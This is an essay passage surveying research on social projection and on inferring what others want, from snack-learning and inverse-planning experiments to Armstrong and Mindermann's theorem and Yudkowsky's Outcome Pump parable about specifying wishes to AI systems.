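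Suppose one host is comfortable at 18 degrees and another at 25, and both think their guest might like anything from 20 to 23. The first will adjust up from 18 and stop at 20, while the second will adjust down from 25 and stop at 23. They know the same things about her, but each settles on the end of the plausible range closest to his own preference.

To test this, Epley and colleagues gave participants information that settled whether a message was sincere or sarcastic, then asked how people without that information would understand it. The participants' estimates leaned towards their own interpretation. They took longer to say that someone else would understand a message differently than to say that the person would understand it as they did. The bias grew when they had to hurry and shrank when they could earn money by being accurate. Another experiment supported the claim that people stop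 adjusting away from their own view once they reach a plausible answer.

The effects of hurry and money are good evidence that correcting for oneself takes effort. They also suggest a way to reduce the error, which Krueger and Clement did not find when they tried warnings and feedback. But the two groups of researchers set different tasks, and people may find it easier to correct for private information than for their own personality.

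The evidence from response times is weaker. People might answer faster when they expect agreement because they start with their own view and then adjust it. Or they might weigh all the evidence at once, with a slight lean towards their own view, and so reach an answer that matches it sooner. An experiment on snacks described below supports something like the second explanation.

### Thirst at the gym

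Preferences and interpretations are fairly stable, but people also seem to project states that will pass within the hour. In *Social Projection of Transient Drive States*, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym to read about hikers lost in the woods without food or water, then say whether the hikers would suffer more from hunger or from thirst. Some did this before exercising and others afterwards, when they were thirstier. About six in ten of those asked before exercising chose thirst, compared with about nine in ten of those asked afterwards.

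Participants' answers about the hikers corresponded to their answers about how they would feel in the woods themselves. Van Boven and Loewenstein concluded that people imagine themselves in the other person's situation and that their present thirst affects what they imagine. Simulation theorists predict a similar error when people don't keep their own state out of a simulation.

Dawes's defence of projection does not apply here. Someone who has just spent half an hour on a treadmill is thirsty for a reason unrelated to the hikers, so her thirst is not evidence of theirs. It might still improve her answer. Comfortable people may forget how unpleasant thirst is, and the gym-goers who had just exercised may have had a better idea of what the hikers would go through. The experiment shows that the gym-goers' own state changed their judgment, but it can't show whether their judgment became more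 accurate, because the hikers were not real.

The same could happen to the host. If he has just carried chairs upstairs and is hot, he may underestimate how cold his guest is, even though he knows she has been sitting still.

### Similar and dissimilar people

In *Inside the Mind Reader's Tool Kit* (2004), Daniel Ames argued that people choose between projection and stereotypes according to how similar the other person seems. His participants relied more on their own attitudes when they judged someone who seemed similar to them, and more on their beliefs about the person's group when the person seemed different. A 2005 meta-analysis by Joachim Krueger and Jordan Robbins likewise found that people project more onto groups they belong to than onto other groups.

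This is sensible in principle, but people first have to judge how similar they are to the other person, often from very little evidence. A host may feel that he and his guest are alike because they laugh at the same jokes, but that is little reason to think they like the same temperature. If he doesn't feel they are alike, he may rely on a stereotype, such as that older people are always cold, which may also be wrong.

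In *Dissociable Medial Prefrontal Contributions to Judgments of Similar and Dissimilar Others*, Jason Mitchell, Neil Macrae and Mahzarin Banaji (2006) compared students' brain activity when they judged people like and unlike themselves. The students read descriptions of two people, one politically liberal and one conservative. In a scanner, they then answered questions about their own opinions and preferences and guessed how each of the two would answer. A lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, was more active when students judged the person politically closer to them, and an upper part was more active when they judged the other person. The lower part also tends to be active when people think about themselves, so Mitchell and colleagues suggested that students consulted their own minds to understand the person who was like them.

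That interpretation is reasonable, but a brain area can take part in many kinds of thinking, so activity in the same area doesn't prove that the students used their own preferences as a guide. Ames's behavioural results are more direct evidence, because the participants' answers varied with their own attitudes.

### Learning a stranger's taste in snacks

The experiments with adults described so far measured judgments at a single moment. In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (2017), Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues followed people through hundreds of judgments about the same stranger to find out whether their own tastes would eventually stop influencing those judgments.

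Participants came to the laboratory after three hours without food. They said how much they would pay for each of 40 snacks, up to £3, under rules that gave them a reason to answer honestly. They also chose between the snacks in 20 pairs. Each participant then had to learn which snack a stranger, called the partner, had chosen from each pair in an earlier session. Each pair came up 30 times, for a total of 600 trials. After every answer, a yellow box marked one of the two snacks as the partner's choice, and participants knew that the box was right 80 per cent of the time. They earned a penny for each correct answer.

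The analysis covered 31 people. They made more mistakes about pairs where their partner's taste differed from their own. This gap in accuracy was largest at the start but remained in the last ten rounds, when they had stopped improving. They also answered faster when the answer matched their own taste.

Tarantola and colleagues described the starting point with a formula. Let Δv be what the participant would pay for the snack her partner really chose, minus what she would pay for the other one. It is negative when she prefers the snack that the partner rejected. Before she sees any feedback, the probability she gives to the correct snack is:

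1 / (1 + e^(−βΔv))

Here e is about 2.72, and β measures how much her own taste affects her guess. If β is zero, she starts at 50 per cent whatever her own taste is. The larger β is, the more confidently she expects her partner to share her taste. Her guess also depends on how strongly she feels, so a mild preference moves it only slightly from 50 per cent.

If βΔv is −1, her prior for the correct snack is 1/(1 + e), or .27, which is close to the 1-to-3 odds that the host in the stuffy room started with. The box is four times as likely (80/20) to mark a snack when the partner chose it as when he didn't, so each correct signal multiplies her odds by four.

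| Correct signals so far | She prefers the other snack (βΔv = −1) | She has no preference (βΔv = 0) | She shares her partner's taste (βΔv = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .27 | .50 | .73 |
| One | .60 | .80 | .92 |
| Two | .85 | .94 | .98 |

One correct signal is enough to make her favor the right answer, and after two she is almost as confident as someone who started with no preference. A wrong signal would set her back by the same factor, but wrong signals are much rarer. By the time she has seen a pair 20 times, the box will typically have been right 16 times and wrong four times. If she kept a perfect count, she would have multiplied her odds by four a net twelve times, or by nearly 17 million in total, so whether she began at .27 or at .50 no longer matters.

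So a prior can explain the mistakes at the beginning but not those at the end. Tarantola and colleagues looked for a second influence in the way people turn what they have learned into an answer. They used a standard model of quick decisions, the drift diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches the threshold for one answer and the person responds. If the process starts nearer to the snack she likes, she will choose that snack sooner, and more often by mistake, even when she knows that her partner prefers the other.

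They compared four versions of the model, in which people's tastes affected only the prior, only the starting point of each decision, both, or neither. The version with both best predicted choices and response times that had not been used to fit it. People thus seem to have used their own tastes as a first guess about the partner, which they soon corrected with evidence, but their tastes also seem to have slightly biased every answer, and the evidence didn't remove that bias. The participants who reached for the bag with the tape in it may have had a similar bias.

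### The same effect without another person

In a second experiment, another 30 people did the same task with the same snacks, but the instructions did not mention a partner. They only had to learn which snack in each pair was "correct", though the correct snacks were again a stranger's choices. The most surprising result was that these participants also made more mistakes when the correct snack was the one they liked less, including in the last ten rounds. They were also faster when the answer matched their taste.

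They can't have been projecting their tastes onto another person, because as far as they knew, no one else was involved. At least part of what looks like projection may therefore be a general tendency to choose what one already values. Tarantola and colleagues compare this tendency to the behaviour of an animal that has learned to associate a birdsong with berries and then heads towards the song wherever it hears it. If that is right, explaining the effect requires neither a simulation of the other person nor a belief that people are alike.

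But on the first trial for each pair, before any feedback, people who knew that they were judging a partner did better and took longer to answer. Apart from the influence of their own tastes, the other group did no better than chance. The first group had apparently used some knowledge of which snacks are popular. Nine in ten participants would pay more for a Twix than for a packet of Polo Fruits, for instance, while a Bounty bar and sweetcorn divided them almost evenly. Someone who prefers Polo Fruits may well know that this is unusual. When Tarantola and colleagues added popularity to the formula for the prior, the model's predictions improved for the first group but did not clearly change for the second.

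So thinking about a person did add general knowledge about people, which is closer to theory theory than to simulation. The participants' priors therefore combined their own liking for a snack with their idea of what most people like.

### Why the bias helped on average

Participants in the first experiment shared their partner's taste, as measured by the prices they offered, in about 62 per cent of the pairs where they had a preference. A person who knew nothing else would therefore do better by guessing her own favourite than by tossing a coin. To find out whether the bias still helped once people had feedback, Tarantola and colleagues used the real preferences of all 61 participants to simulate each one learning every other participant's choices a thousand times. They compared simulated learners who were influenced by their own tastes with learners who were not.

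When the influences were as strong as those measured in the experiment, simulated learners scored an average of 0.69 percentage points higher over the whole task than neutral ones. In the best case, a biased prior alone raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the first trial, but this advantage almost disappeared with practice. The pull on each answer raised accuracy by only 1.2 points at first, and its advantage settled at about 0.2 points.

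A pull towards one's own taste can help even someone who has already learned the right answers, because practised learners still make slips. A neutral learner slips in either direction, but a biased learner slips towards the snack she likes, which is the right one more often than not. The same pull causes extra mistakes on pairs where her partner disagrees with her. The average also combines people with common and uncommon tastes, and those with uncommon tastes would presumably gain less or lose.

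The benefit was larger when the other evidence was less reliable. When the simulated box was right only 60 per cent of the time, the average advantage rose to 1.8 points. The benefit also depended on people having similar tastes. When Tarantola and colleagues replaced the real preferences with random ones, so that one person's taste revealed nothing about another's, the biased learners did worse than the neutral ones, though the loss was smaller than the gain with real preferences. The researchers calculated that the bias they had measured would be about the right size if there were a 5 to 37 per cent chance that one's own tastes would be useless as a guide.

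These gains are small, and the task differs from everyday life in ways that probably affect them. The participants never met their partners, and the box gave them 30 chances to learn each answer. A host gets far less evidence about any one wish, so his own taste should be more useful as a guess. But he can also infer one preference from another. If his guest complains about the draught and asks for hot tea, he can expect her to want the blanket. Participants in the snack task had little opportunity to do this because they learned each pair separately.

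### From tastes to moral values

Almost all of this evidence concerns tastes or passing states. People don't expect a stranger to share their opinion of sweetcorn, or think worse of one who doesn't. Values may be different, because people often regard their moral convictions as correct and not merely as their own. Someone who thinks it is wrong to wake a sleeping child may assume that everyone knows this, much as a three-year-old assumes that Maxi knows where the chocolate is. If so, people should project their values more strongly than their tastes, but the experiments on snacks can't test this conjecture.

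The formula for the prior suggests that a person who cared four times as much, so that βΔv was −4 instead of −1, would start by giving the correct answer a probability of less than 2 per cent. With feedback as reliable as Tarantola's, she would need three correct signals in a row before she thought that answer more likely than not. A host with a strong conviction might thus need several clear signs before he noticed that his guest did not share it, and he might not get them in one evening.

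Welborn, Gunter and colleagues came closer to moral values in *Neural Correlates of the False Consensus Effect*. They asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, for their attitudes to 155 issues, including abortion rights, gay marriage and daily flossing. The 28 students whose results they analysed then lay in a brain scanner and each estimated the average UCLA student's attitude to about 99 of these issues. On some trials they also saw an attitude supposedly held by another student, which the researchers had invented to be close to either the participant's own view or the true average.

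Welborn and colleagues measured each student's bias, meaning how far their errors leaned towards their own attitude. Students with more bias had more activity in brain areas associated with reward. Those with more activity in an area associated with controlling emotion tended to show less bias. Together, activity in these areas accounted for half of the differences in bias between students. Welborn and colleagues took this as evidence of motivated projection, meaning that people overestimate agreement partly because they like to think others share their views.

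If the researchers are right, projecting a moral view could be harder to correct than projecting a taste for crackers, since the person would have to give up something pleasant. But the sample was small, and a correlation with activity in a reward area doesn't show that the students enjoyed thinking that the majority agreed with them. The researchers also used only issues on which each participant differed from the average by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Any projection on such issues leads to error, so the experiment could not show whether projection would have helped across the full list. The bias scores also combined moral issues such as abortion with habits such as flossing, so we can't tell whether students projected their moral views more than their habits.

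The students were also judging a group's average rather than one person, and the replication with American liberals and conservatives had the same limitation. An experiment on how people learn one person's values would have to resemble Tarantola's, with moral choices in place of snacks. Participants would say what they thought was right in a series of cases and then learn, from imperfect evidence, what a stranger thought. Until someone compares values and tastes this way, the best estimate is that people start from their own values at least as much as from their own tastes, but it is uncertain how readily they stop assuming that the other person shares those values.

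### Imagining and asking

Common advice for avoiding these errors is to put oneself in the other person's place. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested this advice in 25 experiments. They told some participants to adopt another person's perspective and gave others no such instruction. The participants then tried to recognise emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, or predict which activities and opinions their spouse would prefer.

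Eyal and colleagues found no consistent sign that perspective-taking made participants more accurate, although most people who heard about the tasks beforehand expected it to. If anything, participants who tried to take the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate overall, and sometimes they were more confident. The instruction made them rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no better a guide.

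This fits the earlier results. Krueger and Clement's students would have been less accurate if they had stopped projecting, and Tarantola's neutral learners did slightly worse than the biased ones. A person who stops using his own preferences as evidence needs other evidence, and he can't get it by imagining someone else's view. A wife who imagines what her husband would think of a film still has only what she already knew about him.

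Eyal and colleagues tested only whether the instruction to take another person's perspective made people more accurate. It might still make them kinder or remind them that there is another point of view. Simulation theorists can also point out that participants without the instruction may have been simulating already, in which case the experiments show only that trying harder doesn't help.

In the last experiment, some participants could talk with the other person before predicting that person's opinions. They became more accurate, while those who only imagined the other person's perspective did not. Participants in the other experiments had overestimated how much they could learn without such a conversation.

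## What inferring goals from behaviour must assume, 2009–2025

If a host can't question his guest but sees her move to the chair farthest from the window, he will probably conclude that she wants to get away from the draught. In the 2000s, cognitive scientists began to describe this kind of inference precisely enough for a computer to carry it out. Their models match people's judgements closely, and building them made it clearer how much an observer must assume to infer anything about someone's goals from their behaviour.

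### Inverse planning

Someone who plans starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. In inverse planning, an observer starts with the actions and asks which goals would have made them sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". For each goal, the observer multiplies its prior probability by the probability that someone with that goal would have acted as this person did. The observer then divides each product by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

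Suppose the host thinks his guest may have mentioned the window because she wants warmth, because she wants fresh air, or because the glass is dirty and she would like someone to clean it. Then she pulls on a jumper. With invented numbers, he might reason like this:

| Goal | Prior | Probability of the jumper, given the goal | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | .70 | .60 | .4200 | .96 |
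| Fresh air | .25 | .05 | .0125 | .03 |
| Cleaning | .05 | .10 | .0050 | .01 |

If he had given the three goals equal priors, warmth would have come out at .80.

The likelihoods in the third column are assumptions about people, just as the priors are. The figure of .60 is reasonable only if people who feel cold tend to do something about it, this guest has a jumper within reach, and she doesn't think putting it on would insult her host. A host who never puts on extra clothes when he is cold might expect the same of her and lower the figure to .10. The probability of warmth would then be .80, as it was with equal priors. So he can project his own habits onto her through the likelihoods as well as the priors.

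A stranger assumption would reverse the conclusion. If the host thought that people put on jumpers when they were too hot, he might swap the figures for warmth and fresh air. He would then give a probability of .79 to her wanting fresh air. Bayes' rule doesn't exclude this assumption, even though nobody believes it.

Baker and colleagues calculated their likelihoods from a model of planning in which each step takes a little effort until the person reaches her goal. The model gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × value), which makes efficient routes more likely but leaves room for mistakes. Options that take more effort have lower values, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If she has two routes and one is better by 2 units, she takes the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 0.5 and 98 per cent when β is 2. If β is zero, she chooses at random,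 and watching her reveals nothing about her goal.

### Dots in a maze

To compare the model with people, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. They told the participants that the dots were intelligent aliens. Each animation stopped before the dot arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

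In one layout, a wall stood between the dot and two goals, A in the upper corner and B in the lower one. When the wall was solid, the dot had to go around the top to reach either goal, and participants thought A and B were about equally likely. When the wall had a gap in the middle, participants who saw the dot take the same path around the top thought B was much less likely, because the gap would have been a quicker way to B. They were comparing the dot's path with one it had not taken, which observers must do if they explain actions by their efficiency.

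The best version of the model, which allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, made predictions that correlated at .97 with the participants' ratings. A simple rule, that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards, did almost as well at .96. The rule failed mainly where the dot's latest steps fitted two goals equally well but its earlier path favoured one of them. So the first experiment gives only modest support for the full calculation.

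In the third experiment, participants saw complete routes and predicted which way the dot would go from a new starting point. The model that allowed changes of goal now had a correlation of only .54 with participants' predictions, while a version in which the dot could have an intermediate goal on its way to the final one had a correlation of .96. People evidently considered different kinds of goal in different tasks. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants chose whichever kind best explained all the behaviour they had seen.

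Inferring a goal from behaviour requires some restriction on the possible goals, because infinitely many goals fit any behaviour. A man who takes a slightly crooked route home could have had a separate reason for every bend. Baker and colleagues handle this by giving complicated goals lower prior probabilities. One detour is probably an accident, but if he makes the same detour every evening, he is likely to be stopping at a shop, because too many coincidences would be needed if he were only going home.

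The model doesn't settle the dispute between theory theory and simulation theory. An observer could get the likelihoods from a theory of how sensible people act or by running their own planning process in reverse. Saxe had argued against simulation in 2005, but she and her co-authors accept that the model fits both views. They propose measuring how observers themselves plan in a situation, then testing whether this predicts how those observers interpret other people in the same situation.

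### The student and the food trucks

The dots could see the whole maze, so the model did not need to represent beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs. In its main example, a Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck visit a campus that has only two parking spots. A hungry student leaves his office and can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

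The 16 participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so they can't have relied on a rule that people want whatever they walk towards. He would hardly have passed the Korean truck unless he hoped for something better, and he turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, which leaves the Mexican truck as the one he hoped to find.

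The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones across 73 scenarios of this kind. The figures are correlations with the participants' average ratings.

| Model | What it leaves out | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | .91 | .78 |
| True belief | The possibility that the student is ignorant or mistaken | .72 | −.02 |
| No cost | The effort of walking | .75 | .10 |
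| Motion rule | Any reasoning about mental states | .62 | .77 |

The motion rule matched the judgements of belief about as well as the full model did, although the researchers had to fit ten weights to the participants' answers. It did worst on desires. The other two simplified models did poorly on both beliefs and desires, so leaving out either beliefs or costs also worsened the inference about what the student wanted.

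In a second experiment, participants could not see where the food carts stood and had to infer this from the path of someone who could. The full model's correlation with their answers was .91, compared with .63 or less for the other models. An observer who knows a person's preferences can use her behaviour to learn about her surroundings. For example, if a guest looking for the bathroom stops opening doors, the last door she opened probably leads to it.

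The importance of costs supports an idea that Jara-Ettinger and other colleagues named the naive utility calculus in 2016. It is called naive because people use it without training. Liu and Spelke (2016) summarise it as the assumption that agents try to get the greatest reward for the least cost, given what they believe. They add that children reason about other people's beliefs and desires in this way by the age of five.

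Because utility is the reward of an action minus its effort and other drawbacks, what people will put up with to get something reveals how much they want it. If crossing the room takes the guest 3 units of effort and she crosses it to get away from the window, then escaping the draught must be worth more than 3 to her. If she stays where she is, the host learns only that escaping it is worth less than 3, or that moving has another drawback he hasn't noticed, such as seeming rude. He also has to assume that she knows what she likes, but she may help herself to a dish she has never tasted and find that she hates it.

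Researchers have applied the same approach to other inferences. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people recognise that one agent is helping or hindering another, for example as the other tries to climb a hill. The observer has to consider one agent's goal as part of the other's. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* presents a model that uses traces to reconstruct behaviour the observer never saw, as people do when they see an open door and conclude that someone left in a hurry.

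These results are good evidence that people treat others as fairly efficient planners, but they don't show that people correctly infer what others want, because the student was a triangle on a screen with no real preference among the trucks. The researchers also left five of their 78 scenarios out of the analysis because the behaviour in them did not fit a rational agent, but someone observing real people can't leave such behaviour out.

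### A planner and a reward

The models can infer what someone wants only because they already specify how she gets from wants to actions. People misjudge, procrastinate and give in to temptation, so an observer may not know how her wants lead to her actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that he can't infer both what she wants and how she acts on it from her behaviour without further assumptions. They were writing about machines that try to learn people's preferences by watching them, but the proof applies to human observers too.

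They use three definitions:

- A policy, π, specifies what a person does in every situation.
- A reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what she wants.
- A planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy. It includes all her skill, ignorance and bias.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a person's behaviour, described by a policy π, if p(R) = π. This means that someone who planned that way and wanted those things would do exactly what this person does. The theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. A planner that ignores rewards and always produces π proves this, because it is compatible with every R.

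That planner is an implausible model of a person, but another case is more troubling. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative, −p, as the planner that treats every reward function as if it were the opposite one, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p chooses the best available action under R, −p chooses the worst. Reversing the rewards as well cancels the first reversal, so −p with −R produces the same behaviour as p with R.

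Suppose a guest is alone in a room on a cold evening and can either shut the window or leave it open. She shuts it.

| Planner | Reward for shutting it | Reward for leaving it open | What she does | What her host should do for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Shuts it | Shut it |
| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Shuts it | Leave it open |
| Ignores rewards and always shuts it | 0 | 0 | Shuts it | Either |

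All three descriptions fit, but they imply different advice for the host. Baker's formula has the same ambiguity, because changing the sign of both β and the values leaves β × value unchanged. Baker and colleagues avoid the problem by treating β as positive, which means assuming that people tend to choose what is better for them.

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the guest's whole policy, so he can already predict everything she will ever do. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is another action. If she reliably did the opposite of what would serve her, she might also say she wanted the window shut when she wanted it open. Asking settled the matter in earlier examples only because the host assumed that people usually answer such questions truthfully.

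Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of what *is* the case tells us what *ought* to be. They call the extra assumptions an observer needs "normative" because these concern what counts as acting well or badly given what one wants.

They also give an example that doesn't need a perversely irrational person. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be going by the odds, which strongly favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Either way she acts sensibly on her estimate of Bob's cards, but the two goals are opposite.

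In practice, an observer could watch Alice when she knew what Bob held, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the observer would already be assuming a good deal about how people behave. Looking inside her head might also distinguish the two Alices, since one is calculating from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But the observer would first need to know which of her brain states represented the cards and which represented Bob.

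### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this remedy and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that fully describes something.

Any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than that minimum. One combines the simplest possible reward with a planner that ignores rewards. Another combines a very simple planner, perfect rationality, with a reward for doing whatever the person in fact does, so that by definition she never makes a mistake. Requiring just the planner or just the reward to be simple would therefore still allow one of these pairs.

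The description of her that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. A full account of a person's planning would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is only a conjecture. They can't prove it because nobody has precisely defined a reasonable description.

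Their argument about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Adding two minus signs turns a reasonable description into its opposite, so the two are about equally simple. The usual simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so even a short addition would count slightly against the reversed version. But the size of this penalty, and even which version is shorter, can depend on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

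A host is unlikely to suspect that his guest always does the opposite of what she wants, but he may face a milder version of the problem. Suppose she says on every visit that she must leave by ten but always stays until midnight. She may enjoy the company more than she admits, or she may find it hard to get up and go. An observer who treats all mistakes as random will grow more confident with each visit that she wants to stay, because random mistakes would not all go the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. This makes the inference more realistic, but it covers only the biases the researchers thought to include.

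### What people already share

Yet people constantly infer what others want, and those others often confirm the inference. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to humans too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone.

Armstrong later attributed these assumptions to an "empathy module", which estimates what someone wants from her behaviour. He suggested that evolution has given people much the same module, so two hosts who watch the same guest reach similar conclusions. The guest also reaches a similar conclusion about herself, with the advantage of knowing her own thoughts. A second module then uses the estimate to predict what she will do. On this account, his critics are right that people can infer wants from behaviour, but the theorem still holds because people rely on assumptions they already have.

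He expected the modules to work well only in typical situations. He counted many situations as typical, including life in seventh-century China, where people thought about hierarchy and good behaviour in ways that would seem alien today. He worried more about minds unlike any human mind. The modules differ even among people. Americans, for example, tend to explain a person's behaviour by her character, while Indians give more weight to her circumstances.

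The reply is consistent with the theorem, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Successful prediction can't show that people have identified the right wants, because every compatible pair of planner and reward predicts the same behaviour. Agreement between people is better evidence, but they would also agree if they all made the same mistake. The shoppers who picked the stockings on the far right probably believed their own explanations, and an onlooker might well have believed them too.

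The assumptions also may not belong to a single module, and they may have little to do with empathy. Baker's model needs to assume only that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently, which could be part of a theory. Children's understanding also changes considerably. The 14-month-olds who handed over crackers and the 18-month-olds who handed over broccoli had watched the same woman make the same faces. A module may have matured between those ages, or the older infants may have learned something.

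One of Armstrong's critics argued that people need no special module, because they can learn what "wanting" means from examples, as they learn a word like "doorknob". Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, while goals are interpretations we put on people's behaviour.

The critic replied with the example of a new factory worker whose colleague keeps hitting a machine and saying that it is "flooping". Nobody defines the word, but the newcomer eventually notices that the machine usually makes a certain noise at those moments and has a loose belt, and he can mostly tell when it is flooping. The critic thought that aliens could similarly form a concept close to ours if they watched enough videos of humans, with a few clear cases labelled "she wants to take a walk" or "she wants to be accepted". They would not need to have human wants themselves, just as a prison guard who feels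 nothing for the prisoners can still see that one is trying to escape.

Another critic objected to the theorem itself, claiming that the same reasoning could prove that computers have no files. A complete physical simulation of a computer could predict what it does without mentioning files, but talking about files is still useful for making rough predictions. Wants might be real in the same sense, as part of a useful higher-level description.

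The argument from examples seems right about how someone could acquire the concept. The labels rule out the reversed interpretation, since a learner who has heard that people putting on jumpers want to be warm can't suppose that they want to be cold. But the labels come from people who already interpret behaviour in the usual way, so the examples pass on the shared assumptions without showing how anyone could do without them. The theorem therefore still holds, though Armstrong's explanation of how people get around it is somewhat weaker, because an observer need not be built like the people he watches if they can tell him enough about themselves.

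The learner must still extend the examples as the teacher would. The critic accepted that his aliens would have to make sense of the world roughly as we do, and that their concept might differ from ours in unusual cases. Ordinary people also hesitate in such cases. If the guest keeps saying she wants to leave but stays in her chair, her friends may disagree about what she wants, and more examples of people in jumpers won't resolve their disagreement.

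### Inferring some values from others

Even an observer with all the right assumptions will see only a small part of what someone cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but his behaviour has never shown this because he has never had one there. He is just as sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom.

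He attributes this confidence to the way values depend on each other. Someone who wants to avoid the flu and believes a vaccine will help has a reason to want the vaccine. An observer can therefore infer one value from another, just as he infers an action from a value. The observer can also work backwards from an action. If a woman called Miriam gets a flu shot, she presumably values being vaccinated, and if so, she probably values not having the flu.

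De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value that a person gives to an outcome *o*:

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*ₙ)

Here r(*o*) is the value the outcome has for her in itself, and the *x*s are other outcomes that it makes more or less likely. The observer calculates each impact by taking the expected value of *x* and its alternative if *o* happens, and subtracting their expected value if *o* doesn't happen. The probabilities are those that the person herself believes.

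Suppose that a cold evening is worth −10 to the guest, a stuffy one −4, and an evening that is neither 0. She thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of being cold with the window open and a 10 per cent chance with it shut, so shutting it has an impact of −1 − (−8), or 7. If shutting it also raises the chance of a stuffy room from zero to 50 per cent, that takes away 2. Assuming she doesn't care about the window for its own sake, shutting it is worth 5 to her. A blanket that cut her chance of being cold from 80 to 20 per cent without making the room stuffy would be worth 6. The host can therefore work out that she would slightly prefer a blanket, although she asked only about the window.

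De Font-Reaulx contrasts this with a simple list of preferences, which could record that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health but not that she values one because of the other. An observer with only the list might assume that she enjoys being vaccinated, and could not predict that she would lose interest in the vaccine if she learned she was immune.

The method works better from reasons to consequences than the other way round. Miriam may have had her shot because her employer required it, or because she was about to visit her grandmother. The observer also needs to know her beliefs, which may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx mentions a man who values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, and leaves open whether someone who wants to help him should give him a cigarette. The method doesn't avoid the theorem either, since it assumes that people want what would serve their other wants.

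The inference also has to start from some basic values. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's observation that a man may say he exercises for his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. In the formula, such basic values are the r(*o*) terms, and an observer has to find them some other way. Heal reached the same limit when she restricted simulation to thoughts that are connected by reasons. De Font-Reaulx can be sure about Macron's cousin because he already knew that nearly everyone wants to stay healthy and unhurt. If the guest wants the child to sleep only so that its parents can rest, her host can infer this from her concern for them. If she cares about the child for its own sake, he has no more basic value to infer that from, and must have learned it from her, assumed it of people in general, or found it in himself.

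## Whether an AI needs an equivalent: arguments and tests up to 2026

An AI system could also learn what a guest values from her, or from what is generally known about people. But if it looked in itself, it might not find anything much like a person. This suggests an argument about what it would take to build a system that does what one person means:

1. To work out what one person means by a request, a helper has to draw on values that most people share, such as letting children sleep.
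2. People can do this because they have human minds, and AI systems don't have human minds.
3. So an AI system can't serve even one person until its developers have given it the values that people share.

The steps are open to doubt. The host did rely on something like shared values when he shut the window quietly, but the theorem about planners and rewards requires only that an observer assume something about how people pursue what they want. That assumption could be much less than a full set of human values. The second step explains where people get their values, but a machine might get them from somewhere else. "Given" in the last step could mean that the system has to hold the values or only that it has to represent them.

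### Genies and borrowed brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that a helper needs all of a person's values. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until it gets the outcome its user specified. A man in a wheelchair wants to save his elderly mother from a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he picks her out with a photograph and sets it to move her as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

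A human rescuer wouldn't think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky believes wishes seem safer than they are because people overlook the plans they would hate most. Ruling out one bad plan still leaves others possible, and he concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A safe genie would have to share the values that led to the wish.

But the Outcome Pump has no information about what the man wants, so the story can't show whether a system with that information would also have to share his values. Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 saying that he meant the essay to bear on what a very powerful AI would have to want, not on what an AI could predict or understand. The danger also depends on how much the helper can do. A host working by hand has few ways to stop a draught, and most are harmless.

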